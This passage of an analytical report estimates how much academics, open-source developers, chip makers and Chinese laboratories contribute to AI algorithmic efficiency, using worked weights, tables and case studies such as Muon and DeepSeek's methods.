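Discoveries that need little computing power may be getting rarer. Barnett estimates that, among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of computing power, the requirement grew about 2.5-fold a year. If hardware needs keep growing at their past rate, the median innovation in 2028 will require about 1,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, more than most campuses have.

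### Small experiments and large models

A university group usually has to test a new method on a small model. A method that halves the computing power needed to train a model with 100 million parameters might do the same for a model a thousand times larger, or it might save nothing because the larger model learns without help what the smaller one needed the method to learn.

A new method might also save much more computing power at large scale than it does in small runs. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew with computing power in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, so a group limited to small runs would have greatly underestimated it.

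Nobody has a good estimate of how often small-scale findings hold at larger scales, but researchers have tested some of them. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimisers in models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Many earlier papers had claimed that a new optimiser trained models twice as fast. Once the team had tuned every optimiser separately, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the speedup from the best ones fell to 1.1 times in the largest models.

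Poor tuning explains much of the difference. Changing only the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, made AdamW up to twice as fast in a recipe that many of the earlier papers had used for comparison.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that the new optimisers' advantage need not shrink as models grow. The best settings change with model size, and searching for them again in a large model takes too much compute. When the researchers used the right rules to adjust the settings, three of the newer optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW between 190 million and 1.4 billion parameters, but this advantage quickly disappeared with the wrong rules.

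The two results may be partly compatible, because the 1.1 comes from models trained on eight times the compute-optimal amount of data. Such comparisons are also sensitive to small differences in loss. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% difference can correspond to a 40% difference in computing power. At least one of the three optimisers, Muon, also works at much larger scale. The Chinese company Moonshot used a variant of it to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, before either study appeared.

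Other methods have had mixed results:

- *Smaller starting values.* Starting training with smaller random parameters lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a model of 0.1 billion parameters but by only 0.003 at 1.5 billion. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers traced the decline to two parts of the model's design, and the benefit returned when they removed these obstacles.
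- *Artificial data first.* Earlier work had tested a first stage of training on synthetic data only in models of up to a billion parameters. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) extends the tests to seven billion, where the method still helps.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) think that small experiments mislead mainly because researchers tune them too little. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they found no reliable relationship between size and performance. With 256 combinations, results from models of up to 34 million parameters accurately predicted the performance of a model eight times as large. Universities have enough compute for this kind of search, since one run with a billion parameters uses as much as 65,536 runs with four million.

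The researchers tested their approach on whether to normalise before or after each layer, a question the field had taken nearly three years to settle. Their experiments used about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter training runs and favoured normalising before each layer, which is now standard.

But the approach has two limits that matter for frontier models. Its predictions become unreliable much beyond the sizes tested, and which design was projected to do best at large scale depended on an assumption about the lowest loss each could reach. It also requires the training data to stay the same, so it cannot measure gains from better data, which may account for much recent progress.

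A careful university experiment can be good evidence about a somewhat larger model, but a frontier laboratory still has to check the method at its own scale. If it has to test ten published ideas to find one that works, the testing may take more effort than the discovery did. That effort is already counted in the laboratory's headcount and computing budget, and it is a reason to give the average academic paper a low weight.

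### Ideas and people

Universities can help a laboratory by publishing an idea or by training somebody it hires. In other industries, training seems to matter more. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) studied how American companies' research responds to university science. It used changes in federal research budgets caused by the political make-up of congressional subcommittees, because those changes should have little to do with how promising the science was.

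Established companies responded to university inventions and to scientists with doctorates, but hardly at all to new knowledge by itself. *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation* also identifies doctoral graduates and patents as the main channels. AI may be different, because machine-learning papers often come with code. If AI is not different, academics' papers should get a weight near zero, and laboratory headcounts already include most of what universities contribute.

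Counting both a supervisor and a former student can count the same contribution twice. Suppose a professor splits the week equally between research and supervising a doctoral student. They publish a method for filtering training data, and the next year the student joins a frontier laboratory, which raises a narrow count by one. The student's work there already reflects the professor's teaching, so the hours spent supervising should not be added to research input.

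The hours the two of them spent on the filtering method are a separate contribution. No laboratory's headcount included them in 2025, and laboratories that never hire the student can still use the method. If laboratories use it, that research belongs in the input series at some weight.

The same reasoning applies to universities as a whole. If they stopped training doctoral students, AI progress would probably slow within several years, so training passes the test of delay. But progress would slow because the number of qualified laboratory staff would grow more slowly, and the input series already measures that.

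This argument assumes that the quality of training stays constant. If better training made laboratory staff 5% more productive each year, effective input would grow by 0.90 log points a year instead of 0.85. With efficiency growing by 1.1 log points a year, r would fall from 1.29 to 1.22. Weighting staff by skill would correct for this, but adding their professors to the count would not.

Weights can also cause double counting. If an analyst counts the former student as 1.5 researchers because of what the student knows about filtering data, and also credits the professor's group when the laboratory uses the filtering method, the method is counted twice.

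### Academics with company posts

Some academics also work for a company. If a full-time academic counts as w and a full-time researcher at a frontier laboratory counts as 1, someone who divides the week equally between a university and a laboratory should count as 0.5 + 0.5w. Adding the laboratory's payroll to a list of academic authors would double this to 1 + w, because the person appears on both.

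Publication data classify researchers with both university and company affiliations crudely. Hao and colleagues assign each paper to the first institution listed for its senior author, so a professor who lists a university before a company counts as an academic even if the experiments ran on the company's chips. Under the same rule, *Small-Scale Experiments* would probably count as industrial because its last author works at Meta, even though its first author lists both Meta and New York University and the project used the university's computers.

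Barnett's labels raise the same problem. Barnett classifies LLM.int8(), a method that reduces the memory a model needs, as industrial, but its first author, Tim Dettmers, was a doctoral student at the University of Washington at the time. Relabelling it would raise the academic total from seven to eight.

Access to chips may matter more than job titles when estimating w. According to the workshop report, internships and joint projects let some academics use clusters at companies such as Google, Meta and Nvidia. While they have this access, academics may contribute as much as employees and deserve a weight close to 1. Besiroglu and colleagues found that joint academic-industry teams had built about 20% of large-scale models since 2012, and that these collaborations often led academics into company jobs.

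### The weights each argument implies

The two sides' arguments imply quite different weights. This illustration uses the 3,000 laboratory researchers and 45,000 academics from the earlier examples and ignores all other outsiders. In it, laboratory staff grow by 0.85 log points a year, academics by 0.10 and efficiency by 1.1. The figure for academics is close to the growth of median research spending at 57 American computing departments, which Allen and Taufer put at about 50% between 2020 and 2025, or 0.08 log points a year before adjusting for inflation.

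One argument for counting academics is their share of the techniques in use. If universities' share of research input matched their 44% share of the K2-Horizon list, w would be about 0.05. Their 19% share of Barnett's full list implies 0.016, and their 12% share of its techniques since 2020 implies 0.009.

One argument against counting academics is that most of them work on other topics and have fewer chips than laboratory researchers. Only about 5% of papers at the leading conferences concern pretraining large models. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill assume, effort per person is proportional to chips per person raised to the power of two thirds. An academic with a tenth as many chips as a laboratory researcher then supplies 22% as much effort, and one with a hundredth as many supplies 5%. Multiplying these figures by the 5% of papers that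 are relevant gives a w of about 0.01 or 0.002.

| Argument | Academics' share of input | w | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published knowledge alone has no effect | 0% | 0 | 1.3 |
| Few relevant papers, a hundredth of the chips | 3% | 0.002 | 1.3 |
| Barnett's list since 2020 | 12% | 0.009 | 1.4 |
| Few relevant papers, a tenth of the chips | 13% | 0.01 | 1.5 |
| Barnett's full list | 19% | 0.016 | 1.6 |
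| K2-Horizon list | 44% | 0.05 | 2.1 |

Barnett's list since 2020 is probably the best guide to recent conditions, although it covers only open models and counts every innovation equally. A weight (w) of about 0.01 seems reasonable, so that a hundred academics equal one laboratory researcher. Even a weight this small could matter for estimates close to the threshold of 1. With academic effort growing by 0.10, Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.96 for OpenAI would reach 1 if academics supplied about 5% of research input. With these group sizes, that requires a w of only about 0.003.

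## Open-source developers and companies behind the frontier

Programmers who post better training methods online without writing a paper do not appear in author counts or in frontier labs' headcounts. Engineers at chip makers and cloud companies appear in author counts only if they publish. Both groups have produced methods used in very large models.

### A contest to train GPT-2 quickly

The best-documented case started with a small contest. In May 2024, Karpathy released code that trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in 45 minutes on eight H100 chips. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan (2024) challenged others to reach the same loss on the same machine in less time. Entrants can change almost anything except the training and test text, and they must repeat their runs enough times to show that the result isn't luck.

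| Date | Record | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's starting code |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Better learning rate, rotary position encoding |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon optimiser |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | FlexAttention, a tool for writing new kinds of attention |
| January 2025 | 3.0 minutes | Many small changes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2.3 minutes | Many small changes |
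| June 2026 | 1.3 minutes | Changes found by an automated system |

Hobbyists can afford experiments this small. At $3.44 per chip per hour, the price Gundlach uses, Karpathy's 45-minute run cost about $21 and a three-minute run costs $1.40.

By March 2026, 36 people had set 77 records in the NanoGPT speedrun. A count of papers would miss much of their work. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, many of the improvements from mid-2025 had appeared only in the contest's code repository.

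Some of the speedup comes from earlier research, though. Rotary encoding came from a Chinese company, and two other techniques came from Google's Gemma 2 model. Crediting the contestants with the whole speedup would count those companies' research twice.

AI systems now compete too. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports that one company's automated system cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. Another company, Prime Intellect, ran coding agents on a version of the contest limited to optimisers. It found that the agents were good at tuning and combining methods but needed human records as a source of new ideas.

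### From the contest to trillion-parameter models

An optimiser's updates usually change a layer's parameters a lot in a few directions and very little in the others. Muon makes the updates similar in size across directions, so the layer also learns from the weaker ones. Doing this exactly would take too long, so Muon uses five rounds of a faster approximation, which adds less than 2% to training time.

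Two academics then at MIT, Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, suggested the approximation in a draft paper that Bernstein sent to Jordan. They were analysing Shampoo, an optimiser that Google researchers had published in 2018. Jordan writes that Muon would have been too slow to be useful with the exact calculation. He worked out other details by trial and error in an earlier speed contest for image recognition.

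Muon improved the contest's speed record 1.26-fold. It reached the same loss with about a third less text, a 1.5-fold gain in data efficiency. At 1.5 billion parameters, it cut one training run from 13.3 hours to 10, a 1.33-fold speedup.

Muon needed further work before it could train much larger models. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, the Chinese company Moonshot added weight decay, which keeps parameters small, and adjusted the size of each parameter's update. Moonshot estimated that this version of Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW, and used it to train a 16-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens. Developers have since used Muon to train Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. The independent comparisons described earlier found smaller gains, of 1.1-fold to 1.4-fold, but in much smaller models.

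The contest's other methods seem to lose some of their value in larger models. In October 2024 Jordan applied the contest's recipe at the time to a model with 1.5 billion parameters and matched the full-sized GPT-2 for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. The recipe cut the cost by a factor of 2.5, whereas at the contest's usual model size it was at least 3.4 times as fast as the starting code. The comparisons use different tests, so the difference is only suggestive, but Jordan agrees that some of the tricks probably won't scale.

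Jordan later joined OpenAI, so a narrow count includes Jordan only after the work that produced Muon.

A rough calculation shows what weight this one success could justify. It assumes that every frontier laboratory adopted Muon, that efficiency otherwise grew as usual to a total of 2.2 log points over two years, and that open-source developers get all the credit for Muon and for nothing else. The last column uses the earlier illustrative figures of 5,000 open-source developers and 3,000 laboratory researchers, and ignores everyone else.

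| Muon's efficiency gain | Equivalent progress | Share of two years' gain | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 1 month | 4% | 0.03 |
| 1.4-fold | 4 months | 15% | 0.11 |
| 2-fold | 8 months | 32% | 0.28 |

These weights are probably too high, because Muon is the contest's greatest success and nobody outside the closed laboratories knows whether all of those laboratories use it. If academics and Moonshot's engineers deserve half the credit for a 1.4-fold gain, w falls to 0.05. That is close to the 0.04 assumed for open-source developers in the earlier table, and several times the roughly 0.01 assumed for academics. Open-source developers may deserve a higher weight than academics because many of them work directly on training or running language models. But there are few of them, and even at 0.05 they would add the equivalent of only 250 laboratory researchers.

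### Shared tools and hardware use

Most developers build on the same free software. PyTorch is a general framework for training, NVIDIA's Megatron spreads training across many chips, and vLLM and SGLang are inference engines, which run finished models. FlashAttention and similar kernels are short programs that do one calculation quickly on a particular kind of chip.

Whether these tools raise A depends on how an analyst measures computing power. The time a training run takes is

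chip-hours = operations / (peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the software achieves. Suppose a run needs 900 units of calculation on chips that can do at most 10 an hour. At 30% utilisation it takes 300 chip-hours. A better kernel that raises utilisation to 45% cuts this to 200. Efficiency has risen by half when measured in chip-hours or dollars, but it has not changed when measured in operations, because the run still needs 900 units of calculation.

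The estimates from published language models and the Epoch Capabilities Index count operations, so they leave out gains in utilisation. Estimates based on the price of running a model include those gains, even after an adjustment for better chips. Tadepalli's efficiency figure relies partly on such prices, so some of the growth attributed to frontier laboratory staff may come from people who work on vLLM and SGLang.

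Some tools affect both. In the GPT-2 contest, a new version of PyTorch cut the record from 13.1 minutes to 12.0 with no change to the training method. A month later, one entrant used FlexAttention, a part of PyTorch, to let the model process much longer passages while skipping most comparisons between distant words. That cut the record from 7.2 minutes to 5.0, and much of the time saved came from doing fewer calculations.

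Gundlach estimates that better use of hardware accounts for only about 1.1-fold of the contest's roughly 30-fold speedup. The starting code was already well optimised, which left little room for improvement. Over a longer period, hardware matters much more. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that matching the full-sized GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026. A roughly tenfold fall in the price of computing power accounts for part of this 600-fold reduction, though many of the latest savings came from the contest.

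Tool developers also shorten the delay before a laboratory can use someone else's idea. PyTorch now includes Muon, with a choice between Jordan's and Moonshot's ways of setting the update size, and NVIDIA supports it in Megatron, so engineers no longer have to write their own version to try it. Under the test of delay, the people who added Muon to these tools deserve credit for the time they saved, though they did not invent it.

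### Research by chip makers and other companies

Research that helps people train models also helps sell chips, so chip makers have a reason to publish it. Much of this research is on low-precision training, which stores numbers with fewer bits. Halving the bits roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can do each second and halves the memory each number needs. But rounding errors can make training unstable, so engineers must find out which calculations can tolerate them. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens mostly with 4-bit numbers, and it performed about as well as one trained with 8-bit numbers.

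Low-precision arithmetic can make A look worse even as costs fall. In nanochat, a small training project by Karpathy, 8-bit arithmetic makes each training step slightly less useful but much faster, so reaching the same performance takes slightly more operations but less money. An output series based on operations would show a small loss of efficiency, even though developers are right to make the change.

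NVIDIA also publishes detailed recipes for its own models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how the company trained specialised "teacher" models for agent work and for reasoning. It trained the agent teacher on batches of 64 tasks, with 16 attempts at each task and up to two hours per attempt, and the reasoning teacher on 25,600 problems, 90% of them in science. Another developer can copy these settings instead of paying to search for them, but a frontier laboratory that has already run its own search gains less.

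A company can do useful research even if its models are far behind. In a comparison by Amazon, NVIDIA's earlier Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 4% of a set of software engineering tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 81%. A list of laboratories based on model scores would leave out NVIDIA and its work on low precision and Megatron.

Cloud and software companies also contribute. Amazon's research site includes *MuonBP*, a paper that speeds up Muon by applying the evening-out step to blocks of each layer and only periodically to the whole layer. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, produced FineWeb, the text used in the GPT-2 contest.

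Non-profit developers such as the Allen Institute for AI and the Institute of Foundation Models disclose the most, so other researchers can see what went wrong in a large run without paying for one. This probably helps universities and small companies more than frontier laboratories, which have their own logs. The disclosures can still contribute to frontier progress indirectly, if a university group uses the released data to develop a method that laboratories adopt.

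### What Amazon and Mistral disclosed

Two recent models show that a company may disclose much less when it publishes only a model's weights. Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December with an announcement mostly about test results, speed and cost, though the weights show a good deal about the design. TrustList's *Ergo launch* lists 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token, and 256 expert networks, of which the model uses eight at a time plus one that is always on. Amazon supplies the weights at three levels of precision, and the 4-bit version takes less than a third of the space of the 16-bit one.

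The French company Mistral disclosed a little more about training. *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company trained its trillion-parameter Large 4 from scratch on 4,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips over about two months. Another three weeks of reinforcement learning raised the model's score on one coding test from 28% to 41%, and Mistral then released the weights in late October.

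The hardware figures are enough for a rough estimate of training compute. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so at 35% utilisation the main run would have used about 2 × 10^25 operations, or up to twice that with 8-bit arithmetic. An analyst could use this estimate to place Large 4 in an output series.

Model weights and compute estimates don't show how a company chose its training data or which experiments failed. Other developers can run the model, adapt it or train on its outputs, but they learn less about how to build a better one. Ergo's weights are probably less useful than a good paper on Muon to a frontier laboratory that already has a stronger model.

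### Deciding which laboratories are on the list

Amazon's results also show that it is hard to say when a company has reached the frontier, because the answer can depend on the test. On DeepSWE, a public test of long software tasks, Amazon reports a score of 74 for Ergo and 71 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On Amazon's own software engineering test, Ergo scores 65, while the other two score 85 and 81.

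It is also unclear when to start counting the Ergo team. Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*, reports that Amazon assembled the team 11 months before the release. An input series could add the team when Amazon formed it, when Amazon released Ergo, or not at all. If it includes the team, it would have to leave out the rest of Amazon, because nearly all of the company's employees work on something else.

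An analyst can choose laboratories by fixing the list at the start, revising it every year, or including every company that has trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power. The following example compares these rules using three invented laboratories.

| Laboratory | Staff, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Reaches the frontier | Passes the compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
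| Hazel | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | Before year 1 | Year 1 |
| Maple | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | Before year 1 | Year 2 |
| Rowan | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | Year 3 | Year 3 |

If efficiency grows by 1.1 log points a year, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Total, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Average growth (log points a year) | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list (Hazel and Maple) | 2,000 | 3,500 | 6,000 | 0.55 | 2.0 |
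| List revised yearly | 2,000 | 3,500 | 8,000 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| Compute threshold | 1,000 | 3,500 | 8,000 | 1.04 | 1.1 |
| All three laboratories throughout | 2,500 | 4,500 | 8,000 | 0.58 | 1.9 |

Under the revised list, Rowan adds 2,000 people in year 3, although it hired only 1,000 that year. The other 1,000 were already doing AI research. The compute threshold causes two such jumps and nearly halves r compared with the fixed list.

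A jump can be partly real. If Rowan's researchers spent the first two years repeating Hazel's and Maple's work, they did little to advance the frontier until year 3. Giving them a weight of 0.1 in year 1, 0.3 in year 2 and 1 in year 3 produces growth of 0.68, almost the same as the revised list. If they contributed fully from the start, the last row is right. The choice between an r of 1.6 and 1.9 therefore depends on what Rowan's staff were doing before the company caught up.

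Another problem with a fixed compute threshold is that more companies pass it every year as chips get cheaper. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 operations to identify models that may pose systemic risks, and Mistral's Large 4 would pass that level even though its scores are well below the leaders'. Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run would stop the list from growing automatically, but it requires knowing the size of that run, which the leading companies rarely disclose.

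The effect of adding a company depends on its size. Mistral's science team has about 300 people. If a list of 3,000 researchers grew by 0.85 log points in a year, adding Mistral at the end of that year would raise measured growth to only 0.89 and lower r from 1.29 to 1.23. Adding a company with several thousand researchers would change both figures far more.

Departures can hide the same problem. If Maple fell behind in year 3 and left the revised list just as Rowan joined, the total would be 6,000, the same as under the fixed list. The series would look smooth even though one whole research staff had replaced another in the count. Maple's researchers might also still be publishing methods that the leaders use.

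An analyst studying a period of a few years can avoid these artificial jumps by including, from the start, every laboratory that was ever at the frontier. The analyst can then test how much r changes when late arrivals get a lower weight in their early years. This series still leaves out companies that tried to reach the frontier and never did, even if the leaders learned from their work.

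## Chinese laboratories

Since 2023, every model to lead the Epoch Capabilities Index has come from an American company, according to Epoch AI. A list of laboratories based on who leads the index would therefore leave out every Chinese developer, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. But like NVIDIA, these companies may discover methods that the leaders use. The weight their staff deserve depends on how often they do so, and how often they only reproduce what American laboratories have already found.

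### DeepSeek's methods

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the data a language model stores about earlier tokens. Models store this data so that they do not have to process those tokens again, but in a long answer it can take up much of a chip's memory. With DeepSeek's method, the model converts the data on each token into a much shorter vector, stores that vector along with a small one that records the token's position, and rebuilds the full data when needed. The model learns how to compress and rebuild the data during training.

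*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses grouped-query attention. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52.

DeepSeek also changed the design of mixture-of-experts layers. A layer with 16 experts that uses two at a time can combine them in 120 ways. Splitting each expert into four smaller ones and using eight at a time keeps the amount of calculation the same but allows 4.4 billion combinations, so each expert can specialise more. A few experts are always active and learn what every kind of text requires.

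Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, tested this design at several sizes. A 2-billion-parameter model matched a model using GShard, an older Google design, with 1.5 times as much expert computation. A 16-billion-parameter version matched DeepSeek's ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, trained on the same text, with about 40% of the computation. Most of that 60% saving comes from using experts at all, which was not DeepSeek's idea, so the 1.5-fold gain over GShard is a better measure of what DeepSeek added. Even the always-on experts had a forerunner, which Dai and colleagues acknowledge.

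Low-precision training was harder to get right. Numbers with only 8 bits cover a narrow range, so if a large block of numbers shares one scale, a single extreme value can force most of the others to be rounded badly. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes three precautions:

- DeepSeek gave small groups of numbers their own scales, with 128 numbers in each group for the data passing through the network.
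- It regularly moved running totals into 32-bit storage.
- It kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision.

In trial runs on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of that from 16-bit training.

DeepSeek's fourth method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), reduces the computing needed for reinforcement learning. An older method trains a second model to predict how well the first will do, then rewards answers that score higher than predicted. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that GRPO needs no second model because it compares each answer with others to the same question. Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answers are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below, so training makes the correct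 ones more likely.

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, for 2.8 million chip-hours. These figures exclude earlier research and experiments, so they are a poor measure of how much research went into these methods.

### Moonshot's optimiser and the reported savings

Moonshot's best-known contribution was the version of the Muon optimiser that works for training large models. The size of Muon's updates depends on the shape of the layer, so Moonshot rescaled them to match typical AdamW updates, which let developers reuse their AdamW settings.

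DeepSeek later used Muon to train a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 33 trillion tokens, and *DeepSeek-V4* cites both Jordan's original work and Moonshot's. It mentions faster and more stable training but gives no figure for the saving.

| Method | Reported saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed attention memory | 86% less stored data per token | Llama 3.1 405B |
| Smaller, more numerous experts | A third less expert computation | GShard |
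| 8-bit training | Up to half the time for the main calculations | 16-bit training |
| GRPO | No second model to train (no figure) | Older reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-V4's attention, at a million tokens | 73% less computation and 90% less stored data per token | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Muon in large models | About half the training computation | AdamW |
| Moonshot's attention residuals, which let layers draw selectively on earlier ones | 20% less training computation | Standard residual connections |

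These savings cannot simply be multiplied together, because they reduce different things. The expert design, Muon and attention residuals reduce the operations needed for the main training run, so they raise A as it is usually measured. Compressed attention memory mainly reduces the resources needed to run finished models, and 8-bit training saves time without reducing the number of operations.

The companies also chose their own comparisons. Zhao and colleagues report that training takes about 250 billion operations per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, almost ten times as many. A 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba takes only 1.6 times as many as DeepSeek-V3.

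### Evidence that American laboratories use these methods

The clearest sign of American adoption is Amazon's Ergo, although Amazon is behind the frontier. Ergo has the same number of experts in each expert layer as DeepSeek-V3 and uses the same number at a time, including one that is always on. This seems unlikely to be a coincidence, though the weights are not enough to determine where Amazon's engineers got the design.

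OpenAI left two of DeepSeek-V3's design features out of its gpt-oss models, which it released seven months later. The gpt-oss models use grouped-query attention instead of DeepSeek's compressed memory, and they have no always-on experts. But they are small open models, and OpenAI may build its best models differently.

There is almost no direct evidence on whether the leading closed models use methods from Chinese laboratories. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats compressed attention memory and GRPO as real innovations, and argues that companies with the most computing power can copy rivals with less, especially when those rivals release their models. That is a good reason to expect some adoption, but the essay gives no example of a leading American laboratory using either method.

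American companies would probably have adopted something like DeepSeek's 8-bit method anyway. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* notes that giving each small group of numbers its own scale closely resembles a format other researchers proposed in 2023. NVIDIA had already announced that its next chips would support that format. If credit depends on how much later an advance would have come without its contributors, DeepSeek deserves credit mainly for showing that 8-bit training works in a very large model.

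Some of DeepSeek's work may also be less useful to companies with better hardware, because it compensates for slow links between chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which NVIDIA made for the Chinese market with slower links. To keep data moving, it set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication.

A rough upper limit for the expert design's contribution assumes that every frontier laboratory adopted it and became 1.5 times as efficient. The design would then account for 18% of two years' progress at the usual rate of 1.1 log points a year. With 3,000 frontier researchers and the 10,000 Chinese laboratory researchers assumed earlier, that implies a w of about 0.07. If American laboratories already had an equally good design, it would add nothing to w. The 0.03 assumed for Chinese laboratories in the earlier table falls within this range, but there is too little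 evidence to prefer it to 0.01 or 0.06.

### The distance to the frontier

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score on an index of AI capabilities. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights a month earlier, and it grows every day until a better open model appears. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

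The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that in October 2026 the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

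Broader measures of the lag also differ. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Its separate comparison of countries gives an average lag of seven months for Chinese models since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. DeepSeek estimates that V4 is three to six months behind on reasoning tasks. Even for a single model, the result depends on the tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted results on 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12.

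### Independent discovery or copying

Suppose an American laboratory releases a model in September and a Chinese laboratory matches it in December. The Chinese team may have been pursuing the same ideas independently and finished later because it had fewer chips. Or it may have studied the September model and reproduced what was new. The scores and dates would be the same either way, but the Chinese team's research could have advanced the frontier only in the first case.

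A very short lag leaves little time for copying. *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a company that instantly understood a rival's method would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 only 64 days after that model's release, so Moonshot probably didn't start its main training run in response. It could still have copied methods used after the main run, particularly if it built the new model on Kimi K3, which came out in July.

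Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. This is further, though weak, evidence that Chinese companies do more than copy. A company that could copy complete recipes would need fewer experiments, but reproducing a method from incomplete information also takes trial and error.

The balance between new and known methods probably differs between models. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, describes DeepSeek's R1 as an extremely quick switch to reasoning models, which OpenAI had already shown to be possible. He sees Moonshot's Kimi K3 as the result of scaling up known approaches well, with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI. By these descriptions, neither model was a major discovery, though both companies have also published original methods.

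Several kinds of evidence could separate discovery from copying:

- *Dated experiment records.* If a Chinese laboratory had tested a method before an American model used it, the work was probably independent.
- *Changes in secrecy.* If American laboratories disclosed less and the lag grew, that would suggest Chinese laboratories had relied on the disclosures. A lag that stayed the same would fit independent work better.
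- *Retraining experiments.* Replacing a Chinese method with the best earlier alternative would show how much it saved, and publication dates would show whether anyone else had it.

Chinese research may also help other followers more than it helps the leaders. Some Chinese companies began building large models only after DeepSeek's success and came close to the best open models in about six months, according to a commentary that Willison (2025) quotes. Published methods probably helped them do this, but catching up does not raise the highest efficiency achieved anywhere.

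### What counting Chinese staff would change

Existing estimates mostly leave out Chinese laboratory staff. A series based on OpenAI's payroll excludes them entirely, while counts of authors or papers include those who publish on the relevant subject.

Whitfill and Wu include DeepSeek, but only for 2023 and 2024. In their model, each company's algorithms improve through its own staff and computing power. The model has no term for what a company learns from others, so DeepSeek's researchers count towards DeepSeek's progress but not OpenAI's.

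There is no good count of research staff at Chinese frontier developers. The best available figure is Dongbi Data's count of 52,000 AI researchers in China, many of them at universities. Their number grows by 0.25 log points a year. The table adds them to 3,000 American laboratory researchers, whose number grows by 0.85 log points a year, while efficiency grows by 1.1.

| Weight per Chinese researcher | Equivalent laboratory researchers | Input growth (log points a year) | r |
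|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 520 | 0.76 | 1.4 |
| 0.03 | 1,560 | 0.64 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 5,200 | 0.47 | 2.3 |

The lower weights are more plausible for such a broad group. Separating laboratory staff from academics would not be easy, because four of the 17 people who wrote *DeepSeekMoE* list a university affiliation.

Adding only the leading Chinese laboratories to the count could have a very different effect on r, because their staff may have grown much faster than 0.25 log points a year. DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023, so they started from a small base. Suppose these laboratories have 2,000 researchers with a weight of 0.5, equivalent to 1,000 American laboratory researchers. If their number grows by 0.25 log points a year, r rises from 1.3 to 1.6. If it grows by 0.85, r does not change, and if it grows by 1.2, r falls to about 1.2. A reliable record of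 hiring at these laboratories would therefore be as useful as a better estimate of w.

### Limits on computing power

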